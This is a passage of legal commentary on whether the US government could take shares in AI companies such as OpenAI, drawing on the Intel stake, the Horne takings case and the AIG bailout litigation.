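The government's stake in Intel is a poor precedent for skipping this step. The Commerce Department received those shares in exchange for money that Congress had already provided for chipmakers, and no comparable program covers a gift from OpenAI.

A gift also has to be voluntary. If officials refused to let a company release a model until it handed over shares, the company could argue, as the Hornes did, that the government was making it give up property in order to do business. The Volokh Conspiracy considers such pressure legally doubtful, though less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan.

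A company that gave in to a government demand for shares might find them hard to recover. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan, and a large shareholder sued. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue.
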